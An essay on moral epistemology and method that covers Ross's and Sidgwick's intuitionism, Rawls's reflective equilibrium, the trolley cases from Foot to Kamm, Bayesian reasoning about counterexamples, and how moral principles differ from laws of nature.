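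Huemer's principle makes it quite easy to be justified in believing in a duty, because the belief does not have to be true. If a demon gave someone false moral intuitions, she would be as justified in trusting them as anyone else is in trusting theirs. Some philosophers therefore add that the intuitions must come from a reliable source, which raises the question of how anyone could check whether they do. The principle can also justify belief in consequentialism as well as deontology. Hurka (2014) notes in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that Moore eventually declared it self-evident that knowingly making the world worse than one could have made it is always wrong. If this seemed true to Moore, he had some justification for consequentialism, just as Ross had some for believing that a promise counts in its own right.

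### How could understanding be enough?

We see a tree because light from it reaches our eyes. Critics of intuitionism object that nothing similar connects us with the fact that promises bind, and that calling this fact "self-evident" does not explain how we could discover it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the usual definition of self-evidence does not explain this, but answers that we can have good reason to think that something happens without knowing how. Numbers do not act on our senses either, yet we know that 2 + 3 = 5. Most philosophers have also given up the theory that we can know only about things that help to cause our beliefs. These replies show that intuitive moral knowledge is possible, but not that anyone has it.

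Audi has proposed an explanation based on how some concepts contain others. The concept of a vixen contains the concept of being female, so anyone who understands the word can see that vixens are female. Audi thinks that something similar is true of some substantive moral claims. If burning a man with a red-hot poker would cause him excruciating pain, that is a moral reason not to do it, and on Audi's view a person can see this by reflecting on the concept of a moral reason. Bedke objects that people who disagree about moral claims don't seem to be making a mistake about concepts. Someone who denies that vixens are female doesn't understand the word, but a consequentialist who thinks that promises matter only because of their effects understands what a promise is, even if she is wrong.

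Other intuitionists hold that we can directly grasp the natures of certain kinds of act. John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue, for example, that we can see that protecting one's children from lethal danger is by its nature something we have strong moral reason to do. This clarifies what a person would be grasping, but it does not explain the mechanism by which her mind grasps it.

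### The comparison with mathematics

Prichard and Ross both compared moral knowledge with mathematics. Mathematical proofs must start from something unproved, which is a reply to the natural objection that mathematicians have proofs. Ross compared the principles of duty with axioms and with the validity of forms of inference, and he thought that none of these can be proved. He added that we use the same reason in both subjects, so we have no justification for trusting it in mathematics but not in ethics.

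This meets the objection as it stands, but axioms have other advantages over Ross's principles. Mathematicians derive an enormous number of results from a few axioms, and anyone with the training can check that the results follow and fit together. This is part of the reason for trusting the axioms. Ross himself holds that nobody can derive even one overall duty from his principles. Mathematicians also agree about elementary arithmetic more than moral philosophers agree about promises.

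One of Ross's examples also shows that people can be wrong about axioms that seem self-evident. He said that the moral order is as much a part of the nature of the universe as the spatial structure expressed in the axioms of geometry. For about two thousand years, people thought Euclid's axioms were evidently true of the space around them, but by the time Ross was writing, Einstein's theory of gravity had implied that they are not exactly true of it. Physicists could test that theory by observing how light bends near the sun. If deontologists are right that no observation bears on whether promises bind, no such test could reveal a mistake about promises.

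### Why do thoughtful people disagree?

Many people who understand a principle still disagree about it, which is surprising if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Prichard replied that only a developed moral being can appreciate an obligation, and that people usually miss one because they have not thought enough about the facts. For example, two people may both accept that causing undeserved pain counts against an act, but disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain.

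People can also agree on which considerations matter but disagree about how much each one matters. Two people who disagree about whether it is right to push a large man off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people may both accept that saving the five counts in favour of pushing him and that his death counts against it. Bedke points out that such disagreement is no problem for Ross, who denied that the weight of a duty is self-evident.

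Ross and the consequentialists disagree about whether a promise counts at all apart from its effects, even though they know the same facts about promises and have reflected for years. Ross admitted that he could not prove that it does to anyone who doubted it, and could only ask the doubter to reflect again. He reported that he had genuinely tried to give up the belief and failed. But Sidgwick had reflected at least as carefully and did not find the duty self-evident. Even Ross and Prichard, the two Oxford intuitionists, explained the duty to tell the truth differently. Ross traced it to an implied promise, and Prichard traced it to other people's trust that we will speak truly.

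The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares a person who relies on her own intuitions with someone who picks one thermometer from a box of a hundred, knowing that some are unreliable. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because we do not always have to stop trusting our eyes when other people report seeing something else. Audi and David Enoch suggest that when someone does not share our intuition, that may itself be some evidence that she is a worse judge of the matter. That is possible, but a person who relied on this alone could dismiss every critic, and her critics could dismiss her in the same way. She needs some separate sign that the other person has made a mistake, such as haste or a personal stake in the answer.

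### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick thought that a claim could appear self-evident without being so, and he set four tests for telling the difference. First, the terms of the claim must be clear and precise. Second, careful reflection must confirm that the claim really seems evident, because strong feelings and familiar opinions can be mistaken for intuitions. A well-brought-up person sees what is polite as quickly as she sees what is right, but on reflection she will admit that politeness ultimately depends on custom. Third, the claims that a person accepts as self-evident must be consistent with one another. Fourth, other people whose judgement is as good as hers must not deny the claim. If they do, and she has no more reason to suspect that they are mistaken than that she is, she should stay neutral for the time being.

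Hurka observes that someone who puts a claim through all this may no longer seem to know it immediately. But checking a belief is different from inferring it. Someone who cleans her glasses before reading a sign still learns what it says by reading it. Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow draw this distinction in reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, who argues that moral intuitions need corroboration. A person who rules out a source of error may simply be removing a reason for doubt, and her belief can then rest on the original intuition.

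Sidgwick expected promise-keeping to do better than any other rule of ordinary morality, because it is simpler and people are more confident of it. He did not mind that it needs qualifications. Most people cannot define a circle, but when they hear that every point on its edge is the same distance from the centre, they accept this as what they already meant by "round". Sidgwick thought they would just as readily accept that both parties must understand a promise in the same sense, that the person who receives it can cancel it, and that it cannot override definite prior obligations.

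Conscientious people disagree about whether a promise binds someone who made it under threat, because of false information, or before circumstances changed a great deal. They also disagree about whether a promise binds when keeping it would burden the promiser far more than it would benefit the other person, or would harm that person. Sidgwick took particular care over deception. If a false statement was the whole reason for a promise, most people would probably say that the promise does not bind. Their answer is much less clear if the false statement was one reason among several, or if the other person merely kept quiet about something important.

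The rule therefore fails whichever way one states it. Almost everybody accepts "promises ought to be kept", but it is too vague to pass the first test. With enough exceptions to make it precise, it is no longer evident and people no longer agree about it. Sidgwick also argued that breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations the promiser deliberately raised. The strength of the duty then seems to depend on how much harm the disappointment does, which makes the rule look less like an independent axiom. He still thought that such rules may be perfectly adequate for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, even though they are not scientific axioms.

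Ross claims only that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, and this weaker claim avoids inconsistency more easily. Sidgwick believed that when two rules conflict, at least one must need an exception. Hurka replies that a man's promise can count in favour of meeting his friend while an accident nearby counts in favour of stopping to help, without any contradiction. The weaker claim also deals with some of the disputed promises. If keeping a promise would ruin the promiser, or would do more harm than disappointing someone, Ross can say that the promise still counts but that the harm outweighs it.

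Ross gives no exact weights for duties. Hurka thinks Sidgwick could not fairly object to this, because Sidgwick's own theory requires people to compare pleasures all the time, and he admitted that they can do so only roughly. Ross believed there is a precise truth about which duty is weightier but that we often cannot discover it, much as there are mathematical truths that nobody knows.

Ross's claim has more trouble meeting Sidgwick's requirement of agreement. Many people who reject the absolute rule would accept the weaker one, but consequentialists would not, and some of them are surely as competent to judge as Ross was. Sidgwick's own principle of benevolence has the same trouble. Consequentialism needs a version of it on which nothing else counts, and that version, as Hurka argues, is neither intuitive nor widely accepted.

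Vague boundaries are a more serious problem for Ross. Suppose a robber lets his victim go in return for a promise to bring him money the next day. Saying that the promise can be outweighed does not help, because the question is whether it counts for anything at all. In reply to similar puzzles, Ross said that a promise includes conditions that both sides tacitly accept, and he thought it enough that the other person would have accepted a condition if someone had mentioned it. Hurka points out that others may think the person must actually do something to accept it. The duty not to harm has the same difficulty, since it is hard to say exactly how harming someone differs from failing to help. Hurka suggests that if we grasp these duties as we grasp truths of mathematics, we ought to be able to tell where they begin and end.

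Sidgwick's principles are also imprecise. For instance, they do not settle whether to aim at the greatest total or the greatest average happiness, which can require different acts when population size is not fixed. A deontologist could also stop requiring precision and say that only clear examples are self-evident. A person can be certain that a man with no hair is bald without knowing how many hairs he would need to stop being bald. This seems reasonable for promises, but it weakens the comparison with mathematics and does not settle what the robber's victim owes. To work that out, most people would compare his promise with others, such as one that a sick man makes to the only doctor who can treat him.

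## Can moral rules be tested by looking for counterexamples?

Moral philosophers constantly use the method illustrated by comparing the robber's victim with the sick man. Suppose someone proposes that a promise does not bind a person who made it only to save his life. This rule would release the robber's victim, which many people find plausible, but it would also release the sick man from paying the doctor her fee. Almost everyone thinks he should pay. So the proposer tries a narrower rule, that a promise does not bind if the person who received it had wrongly created the danger. This rule releases the robber's victim but not the sick man. The next step is to look for a case in which it fails.

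The method has four steps:

1. Propose a rule.
2. Work out what the rule implies about a particular case, real or imagined.
3. Judge the case without using the rule.
4. If the two verdicts conflict, either revise the rule or decide that the verdict on the case was mistaken.

A counterexample is a case in which we have good reason to reject a rule's verdict. To refute Ross's claim that a promise always has some moral weight, a critic would have to find a promise that has none, not just one that something else outweighs.

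### From convictions to reflective equilibrium

Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. Scientists dismiss some perceptions as illusions because they conflict with more accurate ones. Ross thought we should likewise reject a moral conviction only if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. He used this against the view that only results matter. He thought that asking people to give up a firm conviction about promises because it does not fit a theory was like asking them to stop finding something beautiful because it does not fit a theory of beauty. But he also noticed that a scientist who doubts what people believe about the world can go and look, whereas someone who doubts a moral conviction can only think about it again.

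John Rawls, an American political philosopher, worked out a more careful version in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He thought the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules, not on whether special moral entities exist. His method begins by choosing competent judges. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the relevant facts. She looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for her own prejudices, and can imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were her own. Rawls did not require her to accept any particular moral principle, because if judges were chosen for accepting a principle, their agreement with it would not be evidence for it.

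Rawls then used only those judgements of competent judges that he called "considered judgments". The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from her decision, must have heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain of her answer. She must also reach it without systematically applying moral principles, because a judgement derived from a principle cannot test that principle. Other competent judges must generally give the same answer in similar cases.

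The next task is to find principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same judgements, case by case. One principle Rawls proposed lets us deny a person's claim only if we have good evidence that satisfying it would interfere with someone else's. The Inquisition defended itself by arguing that heretics caused other people to be damned. It had no ordinary evidence for this, so its actions were wrong under the principle, and most people now agree that they were wrong.

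Rawls thought that a principle could be sound even if it conflicted with some considered judgements. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that he would have had whatever he chose. When they notice that this conflicts with the rule that nobody is to blame for such traits, they often keep the rule and withdraw the blame. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain the mistaken judgement, for example by a false belief about the facts. He also wanted a principle to settle cases that had at first puzzled competent judges, much as a good scientific theory predicts facts that nobody knew.

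In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach when they have adjusted their moral rules and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. When a rule and a judgment conflict, people may revise either one. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them, so that they do more than make their initial opinions consistent.

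Two people who start with different judgements might still end up in different equilibria. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls against R. M. Hare's charges of intuitionism and subjectivism and Peter Singer's charges of subjectivism and relativism. O'Neil replies that Rawls relies only on judgements that competent judges agree on, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls was systematising one person's opinions. But if all the judges share a mistake, making their rules and verdicts fit together may preserve it.

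### Testing a theory by living with it

Held (1983), in *The Validity of Moral Theories*, argued that we should demand more than this kind of fit. Scientists derive a prediction from a theory and observe whether it comes true, rather than accepting the theory just because its parts are consistent. Held thought we can likewise derive an instruction from a moral theory. "Do not torture human beings", for example, implies "do not torture this person in this prison". We can then follow the instruction or refuse, and live with the choice. If a person refuses and judges that she acted rightly, this counts against the theory.

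Approving or disapproving of what other people do can also test a moral rule. Held suggested that someone may expect to approve when a wrongdoer gets the punishment he deserves, but then see it happen and discover that she believes in retribution less than she thought. Someone else may have believed that the duty to help people is weaker than the duty not to harm them, and be unprepared for her dismay at seeing people starve because others would not help. Held thought these experiences have to be real, because the imagined cases philosophers usually discuss only test whether one part of a theory fits another.

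This test may seem circular, because a person needs some moral view to judge that she acted rightly. Held replies that scientists also rely on theories to interpret what they observe, and that a theory can recommend a choice but cannot make it for anyone. A person can also discount reactions that she attributes to, say, nausea or popular opinion. As for disagreement, Held complains that critics compare a simple observation, such as litmus paper turning blue, with a complicated moral question, such as whether a particular woman ought to have an abortion. People agree much more about simple moral judgements, such as that, other things being equal, it is better for someone not to be in severe pain.

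Experience can correct a verdict that someone reached too easily without it. But the result of Held's test is still a verdict about a particular case, even if the person reaches it in the middle of events. Rawls wanted judges who had nothing at stake, and someone who has just acted has a motive to believe that she acted rightly. She also experiences only the option she took. A man who keeps his promise to A never learns how he would have judged himself if he had broken it to help B. And nobody should break certain rules, such as the rule against killing, just to test them, so philosophers mostly rely on imagined cases for these.

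### The trolley cases

The best-known series of such cases began with *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). In one case, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. In another, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from a track where five men are working onto a track where one man is working. The judge and the driver can each save five people by doing something that kills one. Most people are appalled at framing the innocent man, but think the driver should steer towards the one.

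One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not aim at, even though it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or as a means. The judge needs the innocent man to die, but the driver does not need the workman to die and would not go on to kill him if he survived by clinging to the side of the tunnel.

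Foot had once found such arguments conclusive, but she came to think that another case counted against the doctrine. Doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be a side effect, yet it seems wrong to make the gas. So Foot proposed a different rule, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the doctors would injure one person to help others.

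Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, tested Foot's rule. She replaced the judge with a surgeon who can save five patients with a healthy young man's organs. Everybody she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. To explain both verdicts, she took Foot to hold that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson then imagined that the driver has fainted and a bystander can turn the trolley by throwing a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets the five die but does not kill them. Foot's rule therefore forbids him to throw the switch. Thomson thought that he may throw it, so she rejected the rule.

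Another possible rule is that we must not use a person as a means. Thomson suggested testing whether someone is doing this by asking whether he could still save the five if the one person vanished just before he acted. The bystander could, but the surgeon could not. She then imagined a case in which the two branches of the track join in a loop. If the trolley goes straight on, it will kill the five, whose bodies will stop it before it reaches the one. If the bystander turns it, it will hit the one, who is large enough to stop it before it reaches the five. Now the bystander needs the one to be there, just as the surgeon needs the young man. But Thomson could not believe that an extra piece of track makes a major moral difference, so she concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

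Everybody Thomson asked said that it would be wrong to stop the trolley by pushing a fat man off a footbridge into its path. Her verdicts compare with the two rules as follows:

| Case | Thomson's verdict in 1985 | "Do not use a person as a means" | "Do not kill one to avoid letting five die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns the trolley | Permissible | Permits | Permits |
| Surgeon takes the organs | Wrong | Forbids | Forbids |
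| Doctors make the gas | Wrong | Permits | Forbids |
| Bystander throws the switch | Permissible | Permits | Forbids |
| Bystander, looped track | Permissible | Forbids | Forbids |
| Pushing the man off the bridge | Wrong | Forbids | Forbids |

Thomson's own rule was that a person may redirect an existing threat from five people to one, provided that the means she uses do not themselves infringe that one person's rights. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, but pushing someone off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt.

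Thomson then looked for counterexamples to this rule. Suppose the man is leaning on the handrail, and wobbling it would make him fall. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, but it seems as bad as pushing him. Thomson answered that the means include everything the person must succeed in doing to redirect the threat, which here includes toppling the man. Next, suppose the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing, without permission, land belonging to the one person who would be killed. Thomson was unsure whether he may, but other people told her that he clearly may, so she considered limiting the rule to more serious rights. The rule now fits the cases well, but partly because she shaped it to fit them. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain an exception for redirecting threats.

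In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. She imagined that he can also turn the trolley onto a third track, where he is standing. Morality does not require him to give up his life, but she argued that if he will not sacrifice himself to save the five, he may not sacrifice someone else. *The Trolley Non-Problem?*, a blog post that defends her argument, quotes her comparison with a person who wants to give money to Oxfam but does not feel like using his own, so he steals someone else's. Thomson thought that removing the third track makes no difference. A bystander who would not have sacrificed himself still cannot decently sacrifice the one man, and if he would have, the one man has still not agreed to die. So the bystander must let the five die, and Foot's rule no longer has a counterexample.

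Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that a person may be right to impose a harm even when he is in no position to impose it. Someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives should still blacken another person's toenail if that is the only way to save them. Shaver also considers a more careful principle, that a person may impose on others only harms he would have had a duty to bear himself. This principle forbids turning the trolley, but Shaver thinks we are more confident that the bystander may turn it than we are of the principle.

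Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, doubts that a verdict about a choice among three options carries over to a choice between two. Someone who can stop a murder by shooting the murderer in the leg may not kill him, but she may if killing him is the only way to stop the murder. Kamm also gives a counterexample to the rule that Thomson restored. The driver is heading for five people and can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge in front of it. He will kill either five people or one, so the rule allows him to press the button, but this seems as wrong as pushing the man by hand.

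In 1985 Thomson kept her verdict about the bystander and gave up the rule. In 2008 she restored the rule and gave up the verdict. The fourth step of the method allows both. Shaver replies to her by appealing to what we are more confident of, but Thomson's confidence had changed. Kamm's new case is a better reply because it counts against the restored rule even if Thomson was right to give up her old verdict.

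### Changing one factor at a time

Foot built her cases much the way scientists design drug trials, where the two groups differ only in whether they take the drug. She started with a pilot who steers a crashing plane towards a less inhabited area, then replaced him with a tram driver so that he and the judge who frames an innocent man would both exchange one life for five. Framing the man might be wrong only because it corrupts the courts, so she also imagined a private individual who kills someone and passes him off as the criminal. People are still horrified. Kamm's button similarly tests the suggestion some people had made that pushing the man off the bridge seems wrong only because it is so "up close and personal".

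The most famous matched pair is in James Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith will inherit money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same motive and plan, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. Since the cases differ only in that Smith killed the boy and Jones let him die, he concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If he was right, Foot's rule rests on a distinction that does not matter in itself.

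Thomson (1976), in *Killing, letting die, and the trolley problem*, questioned this form of argument because it would also prove that cutting off someone's head is no worse than punching him on the nose. One murderer might behead her victim, while another punches a man because she knows his medical condition will make the punch fatal. They have acted equally badly, but nobody would conclude that beheading and punching are equally bad in general.

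Shelly Kagan explained in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that Rachels's argument wrongly assumes that a factor which matters anywhere makes the same difference everywhere, as if each factor added a fixed amount to the wrongness of an act. Factors may combine in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that killing doubles the wrongness an act gets from its other features. If those features give it none, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence, there is nothing to double, so killing is no worse than letting the attacker die. In other cases, killing might be much worse than letting die. Perhaps Jones's malice similarly makes letting the boy die as bad as killing him.

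Kagan's objection applies to both sides. Rachels cannot infer from his bathroom case that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters in a hospital, nor can a deontologist who finds a pair of cases in which it does matter infer that it always does. A philosopher can reply by also varying the surroundings, as an experimenter might try a drug on patients of different ages. The number of combinations grows quickly, but if a factor makes a similar difference in many settings, this is some evidence that its importance does not depend on any of them.

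### What does surviving a search show?

Suppose a moral rule has agreed with our verdict in every case we have tried. Karl Popper, whose account of science was Held's starting point, thought that surviving tests does not make even a scientific law probable. A law covers an unlimited number of cases, so he thought its probability was zero at the outset, and no number of successes can raise a probability from zero. On his view, a law's survival of severe tests shows only that we have tried hard to refute it and have not yet succeeded.

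Someone less strict than Popper can start with a small probability. Suppose we give a rule a probability of 0.1 of being correct in every case. The rival hypothesis, with a probability of 0.9, is that the rule gets some proportion *p* of cases right, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. We then look at 99 cases, and the rule fits our verdict in all of them. If the rule is correct, this was certain to happen. On the rival hypothesis its probability is the average value of *p*⁹⁹, which is 1/100. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of the rule is now

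(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

The result depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is instead that the rule is right in exactly 99% of cases, the probability of 99 successes is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, and the rule's probability reaches only about 0.23. A long run of successes is good evidence that a rule is not often wrong, but much weaker evidence that it has no rare exceptions.

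It also matters which cases we choose. Ross and the consequentialists agree that a man should keep his promise when keeping it does the most good, so no number of such cases would help us decide between them. Kamm defends strange examples for this reason, since philosophers construct them, like scientific experiments, so that rival theories imply different verdicts. Rawls's 1951 procedure excluded imaginary cases because he wanted judgements about familiar problems that people had had a chance to think about. We can probably trust our verdicts more in familiar cases, but fewer of these cases distinguish between the theories.

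The calculation also assumed that all our verdicts were correct. Suppose that we give a rule a probability of 0.9 and then find a case in which our verdict goes against it. Suppose also that our verdicts are wrong 20% of the time and that the rule, if it is false, gives the wrong answer in this case. The contrary verdict then has a probability of 0.2 if the rule is true and 0.8 if it is false. The probability of the rule falls to

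(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

So it can be reasonable to keep a rule despite an apparent counterexample. If our verdicts are wrong only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives the rule a probability of about 0.32, and we should probably give it up. With the 20% error rate, a second person's independent verdict against the rule would lower its probability to 0.36. But people with similar upbringings may make similar mistakes, and then the second verdict is weaker evidence.

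If verdicts are fallible, we should also be suspicious when a rule matches all of them. If each verdict independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, even a true rule would have only about a 0.6% chance of matching 99 in a row. Someone whose verdicts always fit her favourite rule may well be using the rule to reach them, which Rawls tried to prevent. Nobody knows the real error rate, because measuring it would require another way to find out which verdicts are correct.

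### Theories that agree about every case

Even infallible verdicts on every possible case would not settle whether a deontological theory or a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts is correct. *Deontology for Consequentialists* describes how to turn any deontological theory into a "consequentialist doppelganger". You work out what the world would be like if you followed the theory, and then adopt the single aim of making the world like that. For example, you could give the value 1 to every outcome in which you do what the theory permits, and 0 to every other outcome. The instruction to produce the best outcome then permits exactly the acts that the original theory permits.

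This works even when someone could stop two other people from breaking their promises by breaking her own. She ranks her own breach as worse than both of theirs together, and each of them ranks their own as the worst. Many consequentialists would object that this is not what they mean by a good outcome, because they think outcomes are good or bad from everyone's point of view. They may be right, but verdicts about cases cannot settle this, because the two theories imply the same verdicts.

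Baumann, in *A New Position in Metaethics*, compares this with a problem in science. Different theories about things nobody can observe, such as electrons, might fit all the observations equally well. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only what it implies about observable things. Baumann tentatively outlines a similar view of ethics, on which we may believe what the best moral theories imply about which acts are right but should suspend belief about why. We could then use whichever theory is more convenient. Baumann describes Suikkanen's suggestion that consequentialism is better suited to climate policy, and a theory based on what people could agree to is better suited to small-scale cases of promise-breaking.

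This cannot satisfy a deontologist, because her theory is about why acts are right. She might argue that her theory explains the verdicts better. *Inference to the Best Explanation and Justification in Ethics* (1997) defends this form of argument as a valid but limited method that is analogous to scientific explanation but not an instance of it. The doppelganger looks like a poor explanation, since we have to consult the deontological theory to find out which outcomes the doppelganger ranks highest. But van Fraassen would reply that simplicity and elegance make a theory more useful without making it more likely to be true.

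A deontologist can also appeal to judgements about why an act is right, as Prichard did with his question about paying a debt. If the creditor's comfort is not why we ought to pay, this counts against a theory that says it is, even if the theory gives the right verdict about every debt. But that judgement about the reason is itself an intuition, and a consequentialist may not share it.

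## How do ethical laws differ from physical laws?

Philosophers treat a moral rule somewhat like a law of nature when they look for counterexamples to it, but violations, which are acts that break the rule, do not show that it is false, however many there are. A law of nature is false if anything disobeys it. If a stone hung in mid-air with no force holding it up, physicists would have to give up the law of gravitation, at least in its present form. But when a man lies to his brother, he violates the rule against lying, and nobody has to give up the rule as a result.

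In the preface to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished laws by which everything happens from those by which everything ought to happen. He added that moral philosophers must consider the conditions under which what ought to happen often does not. Frederick (2014) draws the same contrast in *Moral Laws, Laws of Nature and Dispositions*. A law of nature, together with a body's circumstances, determines what the body does, while a moral law, together with a person's circumstances, determines only what she ought to do.

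A counterexample to a moral rule is different from a violation. Suppose a murderer asks a woman where his intended victim is hiding, and she tells him the truth because she believes nobody may ever lie. She has obeyed the rule, but if we have good reason to think she should have lied, her case is a counterexample to it. A survey of how often people lie would record many violations of the rule but no counterexamples. Crisp, in *Science and Morality*, quotes Sidgwick's observation that explaining how people behave and judge is "essentially different" from determining which conduct is right.

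Pietroski (1993) argues in *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* that moral principles explain why people have the duties they have, even if the principles don't explain how people behave. His main example is Morty, who has promised to meet a friend at the station by three o'clock but finds a seriously injured child on the way and will be late if he stops to help. Moral principles are meant to explain why Morty ought to help the child, whether or not he does. Pietroski points out that scientists also explain facts that are not events. A chemist who has concluded from many thermometer readings that lead melts at 327°C will want to explain the melting point, not the behaviour of any one thermometer. The comparison is fair, except that everyone agrees that thermometers are a source of evidence about melting points, while nobody has an equally uncontroversial source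 of evidence about what Morty ought to do. Gilbert Harman denied that moral facts explain any observation at all.

Observation can indirectly refute some claims about duty. Pietroski accepts the principle that if someone ought, overall, to do something, then she can do it. Suppose Manny promises to fix a broken school bus but knows nothing about engines. If a mechanic establishes that Manny can't fix it, it follows that he has no overall duty to do so. This conclusion also depends on the premise that "ought" implies "can", which the mechanic can't test. Pietroski thinks Manny still has a pro tanto duty to fix the bus, which is why he may owe people an apology or have to pay for the repairs. So the mechanic's evidence doesn't count against the principle that promises have moral weight.

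### Necessity and imagined cases

Most philosophers have held that the laws of physics are contingent, meaning that they could have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives two reasons for this view. We can conceive of violations, such as an object travelling faster than light, and scientists have had to discover some laws by experience. A minority, called necessitarians, disagree. They say that repelling like charges is part of the essence of electric charge, so nothing could have charge without obeying this law. On their view, we can conceive of things that are impossible.

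Philosophers more often regard basic moral principles as necessary. Ross thought that his principles of duty belong to the nature of any possible universe that contains moral agents. Crisp argues that the features that make acts right in this world must do so in every possible world. He finds it odd to suppose that morality could, in some world, require people to cause pointless suffering to animals. The claim of necessity applies only to basic principles. Encouraging children to smoke is wrong because smoking harms them, so it might not be wrong in a world where tobacco was harmless.

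If basic moral principles are necessary, that explains why philosophers can test them with imagined cases. A physicist who describes a spaceship travelling faster than light has not refuted relativity, because Einstein's theory covers only universes where its laws hold. But a moral principle that is true in every possible world must also hold for a trolley on a looped track, even if no such track ever exists. If it implies the wrong verdict in a single possible case, it is false.

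This shows that imagined cases are relevant, but not that our verdicts about them are correct or that we know moral principles a priori. Gold atoms plausibly have 79 protons as a matter of necessity, since an atom with a different number would not be gold, but scientists had to discover this. Someone could likewise hold that moral principles are necessary but learned by observation. Crisp does not think we learn them by the scientific method as people usually understand it, but he leaves open how we do learn them.

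### No moral difference without another difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongs a client by embezzling her money. A second manager might steal the same amount in the same way, from a client who trusted him just as much, with the same consequences. If all the other non-moral facts are the same too, it seems impossible for the second theft to be right. Philosophers say that moral facts supervene on non-moral facts, meaning that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way.

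We can use supervenience to check our verdicts about cases. Anyone who thinks Smith did wrong in drowning his cousin, but that Jones did nothing wrong in letting his cousin drown, must be able to point to a non-moral difference between the two cases. But supervenience doesn't determine which differences matter. In Ross's case of the 1,001 units, a deontologist can point to the man's promise to A. A consequentialist agrees that the promise is a non-moral difference, but thinks it is irrelevant.

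For imagined cases to count against a principle, supervenience must also hold between possible worlds, so that two acts that are alike in all non-moral respects are morally alike whichever worlds they belong to. Most philosophers have this stronger version in mind. A weaker version requires such acts to be morally alike only if they belong to the same world. It would allow there to be "utilitarian" worlds, in which the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and "Kantian" worlds, in which it is always the one that satisfies Kant's supreme principle of morality. A verdict about an imagined case might then be true in a Kantian world without being evidence about ours.

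This strong connection is a puzzle for those who believe that moral facts are not part of the natural world, because they must explain why two such different kinds of fact can't vary independently. The English philosopher Kit Fine answers that in one sense they can. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, he says that necessity has three separate sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. Gold must have 79 protons because of what gold is, a dropped stone must fall because of the natural order, and on Fine's view cruelty must be wrong because of the normative order. It would then be normatively impossible, but not absolutely impossible, for an act of cruelty to be right with all the natural facts unchanged.

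In *What is normative necessity*, Gideon Rosen develops this idea by defining a claim as normatively necessary if it would have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. He argues that basic moral principles meet this definition. Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, replies that if Rosen is right, there is a deeper problem for those who believe in non-natural moral facts that are independent of our minds. If cruelty could have been right with everything else the same, it is natural to ask why it is wrong. Philosophers can still use imagined cases whichever side is correct. Adding a loop to a trolley track changes only non-moral facts, and on Rosen's definition a basic moral principle would still hold.

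### Duties and forces

Ross claimed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when someone ought to break it. He explained this by comparing duties with forces. Gravity pulls a book on a table towards the floor, but the table pushes back and the book stays where it is. This is not evidence against gravity, because the law of gravity describes how a body tends to move, and its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, an act that breaks a promise tends to be wrong for that reason, and if it also relieves someone's distress, it tends to be right for that reason. Whether it is right overall depends on its whole nature. Ross thought that only this distinction between tendencies and outcomes could keep both physical laws and moral principles free of exceptions.

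Ross also noted where the comparison with physical forces fails. A force is a causal influence that one body exerts on another. But when we say that a remark tends to be wrong because it is a lie, we don't mean that the lie causes the wrongness, as one event causes another. Ross thought the relation is more like the one between the sides of a triangle and its angles.

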